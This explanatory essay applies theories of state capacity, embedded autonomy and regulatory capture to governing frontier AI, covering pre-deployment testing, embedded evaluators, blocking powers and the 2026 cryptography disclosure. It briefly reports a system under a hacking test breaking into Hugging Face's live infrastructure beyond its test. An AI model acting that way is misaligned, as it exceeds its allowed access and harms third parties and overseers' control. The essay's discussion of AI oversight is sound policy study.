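# State capacity and embedded autonomy as conditions for governing frontier AI

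## What state capacity, embedded autonomy and regulatory capture mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of firms make these models and employ most of the people who best understand how they behave and where their safeguards fail. A government that wants to regulate the models needs that knowledge, and the nearest source is the industry itself. In *Architecture Without an Architect*, a review essay on global AI governance, Chesterman (2026) writes that states keep formidable means of coercion and regulation, while frontier firms increasingly control the technical decisions, infrastructure and expertise that effective governance requires.

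Officials can try to close the knowledge gap by working closely with the firms, but they risk ending up serving the firms' interests. If they keep their distance, they risk knowing too little to regulate well. Scholars of industrial policy and economic regulation have debated versions of this dilemma for decades, and three of their concepts help explain it. State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it decides. Embedded autonomy, a term from the sociologist Peter Evans, describes a coherent, merit-based bureaucracy that has close, lasting ties to the industry it deals with. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation consistently benefits the regulated industry and harms the public.

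### Four kinds of state capacity

State capacity includes the ability to gather and understand information as well as the ability to enforce. In 1984 the sociologist Michael Mann distinguished despotic power, which lets rulers act without negotiating with the rest of society, from infrastructural power, which lets them carry out their decisions throughout society. A government can have plenty of despotic power but little infrastructural power. It is fairly easy to pass a law that obliges AI firms to test their models for dangerous capabilities, but harder to have somebody in government who can tell a good test from a bad one.

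Wang (2025), in *Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making*, compared the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore and divided the state capacity needed for AI into four kinds. Wang studied the race to build national AI industries rather than regulation, so each kind has to be adapted somewhat to apply to a regulator.

Informational capacity is the ability to collect, process and analyse data on a technology and its effects well enough to make good decisions. The clearest AI example is pre-deployment evaluation, the testing of a model for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards before its release. Chesterman reports that, by 2026, worries about cybersecurity had led the US government to provide for scrutiny of frontier models before release, though firms took part voluntarily and the government classified the benchmarking process.

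Coercive capacity is the authority to direct firms, agencies and society by means other than the market. For example, US export controls on advanced chips let Washington restrict who gets the computing power that frontier models require. This capacity can be fragile. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended controls to the weights of certain closed models (the learned numbers that make a model work), but the next administration declined to enforce that rule and moved to rescind it.

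Extractive capacity is the ability to draw capital, data and other resources out of society. Wang had in mind the enormous cost of building AI systems. Regulating them takes less money, but the government still has to raise enough to rent computing power and pay engineers whom AI firms also want to hire.

Delivery capacity is the ability to coordinate many parties and provide public goods. Wang's examples are research networks and AI education. A public testing facility open to universities, agencies and small firms would be another.

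A government strong in one kind of state capacity may be weak in another. American officials can block a shipment of chips, but under a voluntary scheme they can inspect a model only if its developer agrees.

### From Weber to the developmental state

The idea that a government's internal organisation determines what it can do goes back to the early twentieth-century German sociologist Max Weber. Weber argued that large-scale capitalism depends on a predictable order that only a modern bureaucracy can supply. Such a bureaucracy recruits on merit and offers long careers and a distinct status, so officials advance by serving the organisation's goals rather than by selling favours. It also needs some insulation from society's demands. Weber assumed that once the state provided stable rules, private investors would develop the economy without further help.

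Economists who studied countries that industrialised late doubted that officials should keep their distance from business. Alexander Gerschenkron found that modern factories needed more capital than private investors in late-developing European countries could raise, and that states had acted as bankers instead. Albert Hirschman argued in 1958 that the main shortage in poorer countries was of decisions to invest, and that governments might have to prompt them. Either job requires officials to know particular firms and markets well, knowledge that Weber's aloof bureaucrat lacks.

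Chalmers Johnson's 1982 account of post-war Japan gave the name "developmental state" to governments that deliberately and effectively steer industrial growth. Johnson's main example was the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which had a say over development loans, foreign currency, licences for foreign technology and tax breaks. The ministry recruited some of the country's best graduates; in some years only 2 or 3 per cent of candidates passed the higher civil service examination.

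Other scholars of Japan emphasized networks between officials and business. Daniel Okimoto estimated that deputy directors in MITI's industry bureaus may have spent most of their time with key people from companies. Officials and executives sat together on "deliberation councils" that gathered data and shaped policy. Retiring officials took posts in industry, although a committee inside each ministry assigned those posts. A strong bureaucracy and close ties to business were thus rival explanations of Japan's success. Evans argued that each depended on the other.

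### Evans's study of three computer industries

In *Embedded Autonomy*, Evans (1995) examined what governments had contributed to the growth of computer industries in Korea, Brazil and India during the 1970s and 1980s. The industry was a hard test because, according to conventional economic opinion at the end of the 1960s, none of the three countries had a chance of succeeding in it. Evans read the scholarly literature, government documents and statistics, but relied mainly on interviews with dozens of current and former officials, and compared these with executives' accounts of the same policies. Evans acknowledged that both groups were biased and self-interested, but treated their biases as evidence too and compared explanations from people in different positions.

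Evans contrasts two types of state. A predatory state extracts wealth from society and gives little back. His example was Zaire under Mobutu Sese Seko, where income per head fell by about 2 per cent a year over twenty-five years and officials demanded bribes for ordinary public services. Evans concluded that Zaire suffered from having hardly any bureaucracy in Weber's sense, rather than from too much government. Only personal ties to the president held officials together. In a developmental state, by contrast, selective recruitment and long careers commit officials to shared goals, and institutional channels let them negotiate policy with industry continually. Korea came close to this type, while Brazil and India fell between the two.

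Evans also wanted to ask what kind of intervention a state attempts rather than how much it intervenes, and he named four roles. As custodian, the state mainly polices and restricts firms. As demiurge, a word for the mythical creator of the material world, it sets up its own companies to compete with private ones in making ordinary commercial goods. As midwife, it coaxes private entrepreneurs into a new industry with tariffs, subsidies or just a signal of support. In the fourth role, husbandry, it helps and prods those firms to keep up as technology changes, for instance by taking on research too risky for them. Most governments combine several roles in the same industry.

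Korea could begin husbandry almost at once because earlier governments had already nurtured large conglomerates such as Samsung. The government sheltered these firms from imports for a time and bought their products, and a public research institute worked with them to develop telephone switches and other equipment. No agency's main job was to police the industry. By 1992 Samsung ranked third in the world in memory chips.

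In Brazil, a few engineers in a minor bureau of the planning ministry gained control over computer imports when the oil crisis of the 1970s strained the country's foreign payments. Every company, including IBM, needed imported parts to build computers in Brazil, so the bureau could decide who manufactured them by refusing imports. It turned down IBM's plan to produce a minicomputer locally, then in 1977 gave permission to Brazilian firms that used licensed foreign technology. A multibillion-dollar industry followed. But the bureau's successor tried to supervise every technological link between Brazilian and foreign companies, which was far more than its small staff could manage. Firms that illicitly acquired foreign designs prospered behind the trade barrier, and firms that obeyed the rules and paid for their own research resented this.

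India relied most on the custodian and demiurge roles. Its Department of Electronics had to approve each firm's entry into the industry, each change of product and each increase in output. It was also close to ECIL, the state-owned computer maker. When an expert panel recommended in 1972 that a dozen applicants receive licences to make minicomputers, the department ignored the recommendation. IBM left the country in 1978 after refusing to take on local shareholders, and Indian firms expanded into the market it left. From 1984 some of the department's senior officials led it in loosening its rules, and software exports began to grow.

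All three countries ended the 1980s with local computer industries, and Korea's was the largest and most robust. Evans concluded that midwifery followed by husbandry worked best, and that heavy reliance on the other two roles used up scarce staff and political goodwill. Evans judged the roles by industrial growth, but regulating AI for safety is largely custodial work, so Evans's low rating of the custodian role does not directly apply to it. The evidence about industrial growth is also limited. It covers one industry in three countries, and Korean firms were stronger at the outset, so it is hard to say how much of their lead came from the way officials handled computers in particular. Evans attributed that early strength to previous state support, and based the argument on the overall fit of the evidence rather than on proof of each causal link.

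### Why neither half works alone

Evans argued that autonomy and embeddedness each fail without the other. Without ties to industry, autonomous officials lack good information about it and cannot count on firms to carry out policy. Officials who have dense ties but no robust organisation behind them cannot look beyond the interests of the individual firms they talk to, so they cannot help with problems that require someone to act for the industry as a whole, such as introducing competition that every established firm would rather avoid.

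Korea's own history includes both failures. Under President Syngman Rhee in the 1950s, only about 4 per cent of those who filled higher entry-level posts came in through the civil service examination, and Rhee paid for his political dominance with donations from individual businesspeople. Government and business had plenty of ties, but used them mostly for favours. Park Chung Hee, who took power in a military coup, went to the other extreme. His government threatened business leaders with trials and confiscation and marched them through the streets. Park soon found that he could not industrialise the country without their managerial skill, and the two sides became so close that visiting economists spoke of "Korea Inc." The difference from Rhee's time was in how the government was organised. The share of higher entry-level posts that went to examination candidates rose fivefold under Park,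 and internal promotion became the main route to the ranks above.

Taiwan's textile industry is an example of this combination. In the early 1950s the official K. Y. Yin decided that the island should make its own textiles, although local investors thought it too risky. His scheme supplied spinning mills with raw cotton, advanced their working capital, bought everything they produced and kept competitors out. Output grew by 200 per cent in three years. The government then gradually reduced the protection and tied export quotas to the quality and price of the goods, whereas many other governments have found themselves unable to stop supporting an infant industry. Support that depends on measurable performance, and ends when a firm fails to deliver, is called reciprocity. It requires officials who know the industry well enough to measure performance and are willing to withdraw support.

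Embedded autonomy may not last. By the end of the 1980s, the computer firms that governments had fostered were forming alliances with multinational companies and needed less state support. Evans found growth, but also found that the success of the state's efforts could undercut political support for continuing them. Critics of state intervention in the 1980s had instead predicted a stagnant but politically stable partnership between officials and the firms they protected.

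### What counts as capture

The standard case against all such closeness comes from the economist George Stigler. His 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation* starts from the observation that only the state has the power to coerce, which is valuable to firms. Its central thesis is that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and "designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

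Stigler listed four things that an industry may seek from the state: direct subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products or in favour of complementary ones, and officially enforced price-fixing. Control of entry is often worth more than cash, because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy. Stigler noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not admitted any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. He also cited weight rules from the early 1930s, when Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck twice the load if it served only one railway station and so did not compete with the railways. Some regulation burdens industry, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, but Stigler regarded it as the exception.

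Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", though it is now hard to discuss one without the other. Critics have objected especially to the words "as a rule". An essay in the online publication ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss define capture more narrowly, in a book that Wallach reviewed and quoted. They describe it as a result or process in which regulation, in law or in application, moves consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and toward the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Under this definition, a single decision that favours the industry is not capture, and neither is a decision that serves both the industry and the public.

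Regulatory capture is different from ordinary influence. Suppose an AI firm tells a regulator that a proposed test would miss the danger it is meant to detect, and the regulator agrees and changes the test. The firm has influenced the regulator, and if the firm was right, the public is better off. It would be capture if firms' objections regularly prevailed whether or not they were right.

Corruption differs from capture. A corrupt official trades a decision for private gain, and can do so in an agency whose regulation as a whole still serves the public. Capture does not require bribes, since regulators may simply come to see the industry's problems as their own. In Evans's cases, the agencies that governed computers in Brazil and India handed out access to highly protected markets, which should have attracted bribes. Yet they were reputed to be remarkably clean compared with the governments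 around them. Reputation is weak evidence, but in India's case it came partly from managers who had to deal with the agency.

It is still hard to decide what the public interest is. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that one could check whether industry has pulled policy away from the statutes a legislature has passed. This works fairly well for drugs or aviation, which have detailed statutes, but poorly where officials examine AI models under voluntary arrangements, because there may be no statutory purpose to compare the results with.

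A regulator with no experts of its own might follow the firms' advice on every question, even if no firm had schemed for it. Carpenter and Moss's condition about intent seems to exclude this case, yet the public would be no better protected than if the firms had schemed. Because firms know so much more about frontier AI than regulators do, it makes sense to judge capture by the outcome and treat intent as a separate question about its cause.

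Suspicious circumstances are not enough to prove regulatory capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) complain that observers diagnose it far too readily, and they give the example of an 1892 letter by Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general. Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the act that created the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because he expected such a body to become more sympathetic to the railways as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss note that it shows only what one interested observer predicted.

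### Autonomy from firms and independence from politicians

People often call a regulator "independent" without saying whether they mean independent of firms or of elected leaders. Autonomy, in the sense that matters for capture, is an agency's ability to form its own judgement and act on it against the wishes of firms. Political independence is protection from case-by-case direction by elected leaders, and an agency may have either without the other.

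Korea's Economic Planning Board had little protection from political direction, since Park chose it to lead economic policy and a deputy prime minister ran it. But it belonged to a government that could tell a conglomerate to take over a failing company. The Civil Aeronautics Board had the reverse problem, if Stigler was right. It was formally an independent commission, but it shielded established airlines from competition for decades.

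No business group or social class controlled Mobutu's state in Zaire, so in one sense it was highly autonomous. But its officials could not pursue any common goal, because each was out for personal gain. Similarly, freedom from outside pressure does little to help a regulator that has no collective judgement to act on.

### Five questions to ask of any arrangement

These concepts are abstract, and governments rarely fit an ideal type. Five questions make the concepts concrete enough to compare countries or agencies.

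1. Who holds the expertise? An agency that cannot check what firms tell it has to take their word or guess. Numbers matter as well as talent: the agencies in Brazil and India had able people, but too few for the volume of proposals that reached them.

2. Through what channels does that expertise reach officials? Standing councils, staff exchanges and formal testing agreements outlast the individuals involved, and others can inspect them. Private friendships offer neither advantage. The number of firms on the other end also matters. Korea's ties ran to a handful of giant companies, and Evans thought this was about as concentrated as such ties could become before the interests of single firms took over. Frontier AI has a similarly short list of firms.

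3. Can the regulator refuse a firm? This is the practical test of autonomy. Brazil's import bureau had the legal power to say no to IBM and used it. A regulator that has never refused anyone is harder to read, since the firms may be complying or the regulator may be giving way, and one has to look at individual decisions to find out which.

4. Must the regulator also promote the industry? Officials whose success depends on an industry's growth have a reason to overlook its faults. India's Department of Electronics shows a related problem, because private firms suspected it of holding them back to protect ECIL. The same pressure could arise wherever a government hopes that an AI firm will become its national champion, a domestic company it favours because it wants the country to have a leading producer.

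5. Who watches both sides? Regulators and firms that work closely together may come to agree on things that people outside would reject. Evans conceded that embedded autonomy in its original form tied the state to industrial capital and left other groups out, and looked to the Indian state of Kerala and to Austria for signs that ties to labour as well might prove more durable. For AI, the outsiders could include legislatures, courts, auditors, journalists and independent researchers. They need something to look at, and when a government classifies the way it tests models, most of them cannot tell whether the tests are any good.

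## The case for close working ties between regulators and AI firms

Of the five questions, people who want regulators to work closely with AI firms care most about who holds the expertise. They think the firms hold most of it and that officials cannot learn enough from what the firms choose to publish. They therefore want officials to test models before release, exchange staff with the firms and, in the most ambitious proposals, have evaluators working inside them.

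### Why rules written from outside go wrong

One reason for close ties is the speed of AI progress. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs the leading frontier developer Anthropic, likened political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. In four years, he wrote, models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A legislature that began drafting a testing rule at the start of that period would have had much weaker models in mind.

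A rule can also be up to date but apply at the wrong stage of development. Jake Taylor helped start the US government's AI safety work in 2023 at NIST, the federal standards agency, which now houses a testing body called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Taylor's *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) compares AI testing with chip-making. A manufacturer can test a finished wafer and learn only that it failed, or measure at every step and learn which step went wrong while there is still time to act. Taylor thinks frontier AI evaluation still largely resembles testing the finished wafer, even though a new product ships every six months. The 2023 effort built a consortium of more than 200 organisations, and Taylor credits it with spreading norms on issues such as biodefence and child safety. But Taylor also writes that "what we got wrong was placement", because the evaluators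 needed to work inside and alongside the laboratories and had neither the money nor the access to do so.

Regulators also need knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which test results the engineers distrust or how much effort it takes to bring out a model's full abilities. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that the second matters because a model's performance depends heavily on the software built around it and on how much computing power it gets while answering. They report that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, generally the better model, on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes). A tester with a small budget and a poor set-up could record a dangerous model as harmless.

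Longer company reports would not solve this. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei acknowledged that although Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

*Regulation as Partnership* (Hurwitz 2023) argues more generally that regulation is often more productive as a partnership than as a contest, because a partnership aligns the two sides' incentives. A firm that expects a penalty for every fault it admits will admit few. The argument is plausible, but Hurwitz draws on public-private partnerships, often for building infrastructure, in which both sides want the project built. A safety regulator will sometimes want to hold back a model that its developer wants to sell, and a partnership agreement would not remove that conflict.

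### Governed interdependence

The political scientist Linda Weiss gave this outlook its best theoretical form in the 1990s, in work on government and industry in East Asia. Weiss used the term "governed interdependence" for a negotiated relationship in which government and firms each keep their autonomy but work toward broader goals that the state sets and monitors. In the forms Weiss described, the state may support firms in return for performance, carry part of the risk of entering a new industry, leave some tasks to industry associations, or develop technology jointly with firms.

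Evans began with the internal organisation of the bureaucracy and then added its ties to business, whereas Weiss put the relationship between the two at the centre. In Weiss's account, strong, well-organised firms need not weaken a state, because they give it capable partners to act through, and the state's strength lies partly in its skill at coordinating them. The ties also carry information. *The Adaptive Developmental State in East Asia* (Wong, 2004) described networks of officials and industry leaders that helped carry out policy and also passed market and industrial intelligence to the state.

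Officials and AI firms need each other, though what the firms need is less obvious. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, point to assets that only governments hold, such as undisclosed software vulnerabilities, data on dangerous pathogens and expertise in nuclear physics. Someone who combined a model with these assets might get it to do things that its developer had no means of testing. Developers could work with national security authorities on evaluations that include the assets, though the results would be hard to generalise. OpenAI's policy blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), likewise lists classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computing among the things no private company can replicate.

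So governments and AI firms depend on each other, but that interdependence may not be governed in Weiss's sense, which requires the state to set the goals and monitor progress toward them. Most existing ties between governments and AI firms let the firm decide how far it takes part.

### What officials learn from each tie, and what firms can keep back

**Voluntary testing agreements** are standing arrangements under which a developer lets a public body examine its models. American developers have them with CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute. A body that tests several firms' models can compare them, which is hard for any one firm to do, and it gets some notice of what is coming. But the developer can still decide which models to offer, and it can withhold the most worrying one.

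Such an agreement gives testers early access to a model, and the value of that access depends on what the developer hands over. Testers who get only the public version, with its safeguards running, learn how well the safeguards hold. To find out what the model could do if somebody defeated the safeguards, they need a version without them. They also need time, because better software and more computing power greatly improve their results. Even generous access before release doesn't cover changes the firm makes afterwards, and it may not cover models the firm uses only internally.

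Secondments are the best way to pass on unwritten knowledge because the person who has it moves to the agency. OpenAI wants flexible hiring rules for CAISI and a path for experienced researchers to serve temporary "tours of duty" in government. An engineer who has run evaluations at an AI laboratory can tell agency colleagues which questions a developer would prefer to avoid. However, the firm can still bind that engineer to confidentiality, and the knowledge soon becomes outdated because the field moves so fast. Many seconded staff will also expect to return to the industry, which may affect how hard they press it.

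**Incident reporting** gives officials evidence from real use, which no test fully reproduces. OpenAI proposes that companies report critical safety incidents involving deployed models, including dangerous behaviour by a model and unauthorised access to the weights. But a firm can report only what it has noticed. In the summer of 2026, a system using OpenAI's models in a test of hacking ability found a security loophole and got into the live infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. By Taylor's account, Hugging Face had already spotted the break-in and shut it down, and OpenAI took another five days to link it to its own test. Even under a strict duty to report, OpenAI could not have told officials before it made that link. Because the break-in happened during an evaluation, a rule limited to deployed models might not have covered it.

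**Shared testing tools** let officials, firms and outsiders run the same test and compare results. The US government already has a classified benchmark for hacking ability, and Taylor wants CAISI to publish a second, public tier of evaluations. The model is NIST's validation programme for cryptographic products, which has run since 1995 and which federal purchasing helped establish. Taylor notes that federal encryption algorithms are also public, in response to the worry that public tests show adversaries what to evade. The comparison is imperfect, since a developer can train a model to do well on a published test without making it safer. Firms can also keep their best tests private, so officials may not know that the shared ones are too easy.

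### Evaluators inside the laboratory

The closest tie is for evaluators to work at the company full time. They could see how safety practices operate between releases, compare the written policy with what staff do, and hear about failures that never appear in a report. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported Anthropic's commitment to this in September 2026, and Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators.

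Nuclear power offers a precedent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first authorised resident inspectors in 1977 and expanded the programme after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The inspectors live near the plant and work there every day. NRC regulations require the operator to open its records, premises and activities to inspection, provide office space on site, and give inspectors the same access as regular employees once they have met the plant's security and radiation-safety requirements. Plant staff may not warn each other that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to. The commission has traditionally limited a posting at one plant to seven years so that inspectors do not become too attached to the people they inspect. Inspectors cannot close a reactor on their own, but they report to the NRC, which can order a shutdown.

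The "employee-like access" that Amodei describes for AI evaluators is close to the NRC's standard, but the surrounding arrangements differ a lot. Resident inspectors are public officials with a legal right to enter a plant that cannot run without a licence, while Anthropic's evaluators are outsiders whom the company invited in. A nuclear inspector can also check a plant against detailed technical requirements, whereas there is no agreement yet on what a safe frontier model looks like. Rotation would also be awkward because there are only a few frontier laboratories, and an evaluator who moved from one to the next would carry a direct rival's secrets.

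### What Amodei proposed in November 2026

Amodei now wants to turn several of these ties into legal duties. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements. Congress has not passed it.

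The first three deal mainly with information. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or private organisations they license, would carry out mandatory tests. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators, who would check whether its safety practices were adequate and worked as described.

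The last two elements deal with pace. The first is a waiting period, of perhaps 60 to 90 days initially, before a company could use a much more capable model to improve its successors. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. The second would let the government block a release, training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, through a defined administrative process meant to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions. Federal law would mostly set a minimum that states could exceed, and companies that complied could still be sued.

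Anthropic also took some steps voluntarily, including a 14-day trial waiting period and a six-week delay to a pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training a model. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the legal waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and Anthropic's own version by about two weeks if it stayed in force throughout. The six-week delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These figures are all very uncertain, but based on them, the voluntary steps seem to matter more as practice than for slowing AI development.

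Lifland supports the testing, the embedded evaluators and the power to block models, but doubts that any procedure can keep contested judgement calls out of blocking decisions, because the science of risk assessment is too immature. This matters for close ties because, when no agreed measurement settles a question, officials must use their own judgement or adopt the firm's, and those who work beside the firm's engineers all day may find it natural to adopt the firm's.

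Taking a blueprint for regulation from a company it would regulate is also odd. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's advocacy has drawn accusations of regulatory capture. The plan's contents partly counter that accusation, because they include a power to stop Anthropic's own training runs, which is not on Stigler's list of what industries usually ask for.

### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

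On 2 December 2026, three US federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI identified themselves as the companies in a joint statement. They wrote that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm and saw no immediate threat to the public.

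The ties gave the government time to urge people to move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers, before anyone had published an attack. The companies wrote that NIST's post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Both companies brought their own switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Officials could also learn that two teams had found such weaknesses independently, which neither laboratory would necessarily have known alone. Two independent discoveries make it more likely that a third team, perhaps in another country, will find the weaknesses too.

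The firms' expertise gave officials good information, but officials still had to agree among themselves on a clear message to the public. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) described two federal statements from the same day. The three agencies jointly found no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA, in its own notice, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the conflicting warnings rattled markets, and that the companies and the administration then coordinated to calm people down.

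The episode depended largely on the companies choosing to test their models for this ability and take the results to the government. Their statement cites no legal duty to do either. OpenAI's proposed reporting rule would probably not have applied, because the models were unreleased. The companies are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot check the claim that they acted "promptly". Even an embedded evaluator might have missed the findings, because both firms restricted access to them, and employee-like access may not include what most employees cannot see.

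Anthropic had been more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Those attacks affected no system in use, so publishing them carried little risk. Secrecy was easier to justify in December, but it left the public relying on two companies and the officials they had consulted, with hardly anyone else able to judge whether they had struck the right balance.

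### If a firm withdraws its cooperation

A company that dislikes a test result can submit its next model late or not at all. An agency that knows this has a reason to soften its findings. This could weaken oversight long before any company stops cooperating, and it would be hard to see from outside.

For the voluntary period, Amodei relies on competition over reputation, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Recruits tell rival companies that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, and the rivals take an interest in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear. The mechanism also works only for practices that recruits and customers can see. They would notice if a company expelled its evaluators, but probably not if it gave them slightly less access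 each year.

Government purchasing offers firmer leverage. Taylor proposes that agencies require evidence from public tests before they buy an AI system, and OpenAI proposes barring federal use of unevaluated frontier models. These rules would give a firm with government customers a reason to keep cooperating, but they would do much less about a model that a company keeps for its own use.

The remaining answer is to make access compulsory, but the two companies disagree about whether the government should also be able to block a release. OpenAI's plan would eventually require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not "approve or block deployments", so a firm could publish the findings, explain its response and release the model anyway. If CAISI could not finish in time, for example because it lacked staff or hardware,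 the developer could go ahead without penalty. Amodei's version adds the power to block a release, which makes it closer to what Weiss meant by "governed".

A law can force a company to hand over a model and admit inspectors, but it cannot easily make an engineer mention that a result looked strange. The better version of the case for close ties therefore combines legal powers with daily cooperation. At a US nuclear plant, for example, staff deal with the resident inspector every day and know that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut the reactor down.

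## The case for keeping regulators at a distance from AI firms

Critics of close ties between regulators and AI firms agree that officials need to know what the firms know. They object to getting that knowledge from the firms, because an agency that does so comes to depend on them, even if its officials are honest and the firms mean well. They would rather have a regulator that can still do its job when firms stop cooperating. It would need statutory powers, so that its access to models does not depend on the firms' goodwill. It would also need funding the firms do not control and rules simple enough to enforce without asking firms to interpret them.

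The argument for statutory power came up in September 2026, after Amodei compared independent monitoring of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to bank supervision. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replied that bank supervision works only because the government can impose serious penalties. Karpf also pointed out that Amodei's worries about AI had not led Anthropic to delay its stock market listing.

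Separate funding is hard to arrange. If firms pay fees to the agency, they may gain a say in how it works. Wallach reports in *What Is Regulatory Capture?* that Carpenter, who doubts many claims of capture, has some sympathy for this complaint about the US Food and Drug Administration, which relies on fees from drug companies. But if the legislature funds the agency, firms can lobby to keep its budget small.

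### How contact turns into dependence

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) studied how the industry influences American AI policy. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of the interviews were with Europeans. The interviewer showed people a list of channels of influence and asked which mattered most at the time.

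| Channel | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence through academics | 10 |
| Control of information | 9 |
| Deference to high-status people | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

These counts measure how often experts thought of a channel, which may differ from how much it changed policy. The list may have prompted some answers, and the study did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Still, money for politicians, the crudest channel, ranked well below channels that shape what officials think about.

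**Agenda-setting** is influence over which problems officials consider and which solutions seem normal. Interviewees said companies told policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose an arms race with China, or that safety conflicts with innovation. A company can also publish its own safety policy and so give lawmakers a template. Or it can keep the discussion on engineering details. One interviewee compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, which it knows far better than its critics and can produce at will.

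The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, thinks AI companies have already persuaded governments to regulate safety in step with them. It argues that most safety work has been voluntary and industry-led, and that the American and British testing institutes developed standards with companies such as Anthropic and Scale AI. Collaboration alone does not prove this, since a testing institute might work with a developer because it has no other way to see the model. AI Now's better evidence is how companies responded to a proposed binding rule. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress in 2023 that regulation was essential, but fifteen months later OpenAI was lobbying against SB 1047, a California proposal that the governor eventually vetoed. The bill would have required documentation and review of the most advanced models.

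Lobbying is the most visible channel. Wei and colleagues cite a finding that industry organisations hired 85 per cent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023, when the total number had grown by 120 per cent in a year. One interviewee noted that 77 per cent of the AI meetings that senior members of the European Commission registered in 2023 were with industry. Some of that contact is useful because officials need technical advice, but the imbalance matters because they hear much less from anyone who could contradict that advice.

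**Control of information** is a more serious problem for a regulator than for a legislator, because a regulator has to apply rules to particular models. A firm can withhold information without lying. Interviewees mentioned that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, when the industry norm was still to release such data. Shapiro (2012), in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, argues that industry can defeat even public-spirited regulators by dominating the information that reaches them. Shapiro would therefore presume capture whenever an agency consistently adopts safety policies that the regulated firms proposed. That presumption seems too strict for frontier AI at the moment, because the firms wrote many of the existing safety practices and an agency might adopt them for lack of alternatives. But consistent adoption would be a reasonable trigger for an outside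 review.

The revolving door is the movement of staff between government and industry. Two interviewees independently brought up Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act that would have covered Mistral. Another recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had gone to Microsoft, which became the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. The revolving door can influence officials long before they change jobs, if they avoid offending a likely employer. Interviewees disagreed about how much it mattered in 2024, but several expected it to matter more once there were rules to interpret, because firms would value the people who wrote them.

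The hardest channel of capture to detect is a shared outlook, which the legal scholar James Kwak, writing about financial regulation, calls "cultural capture". Moss and Carpenter's *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* describes it as regulators adopting an industry's view of the world so completely that they sincerely believe they serve the public by advancing its agenda. Kwak argues that this can happen when regulators identify with the people they regulate, defer to high-status executives, or avoid conflict with people they meet face to face.

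AI evaluators who worked inside a laboratory would be exposed to all three. In 2024 seven interviewees worried about status, and some said that elected officials liked to be close to famous technology executives. None of them thought that regulators had begun to identify with the industry. But hardly any officials were working beside AI engineers then, so the interviews are weak evidence of what daily contact would do. Cultural capture is also difficult to prove. Kwak concedes that it is hard to know whether, given the evidence available at the time, the financial deregulation before the 2008 crisis was clearly against the public interest.

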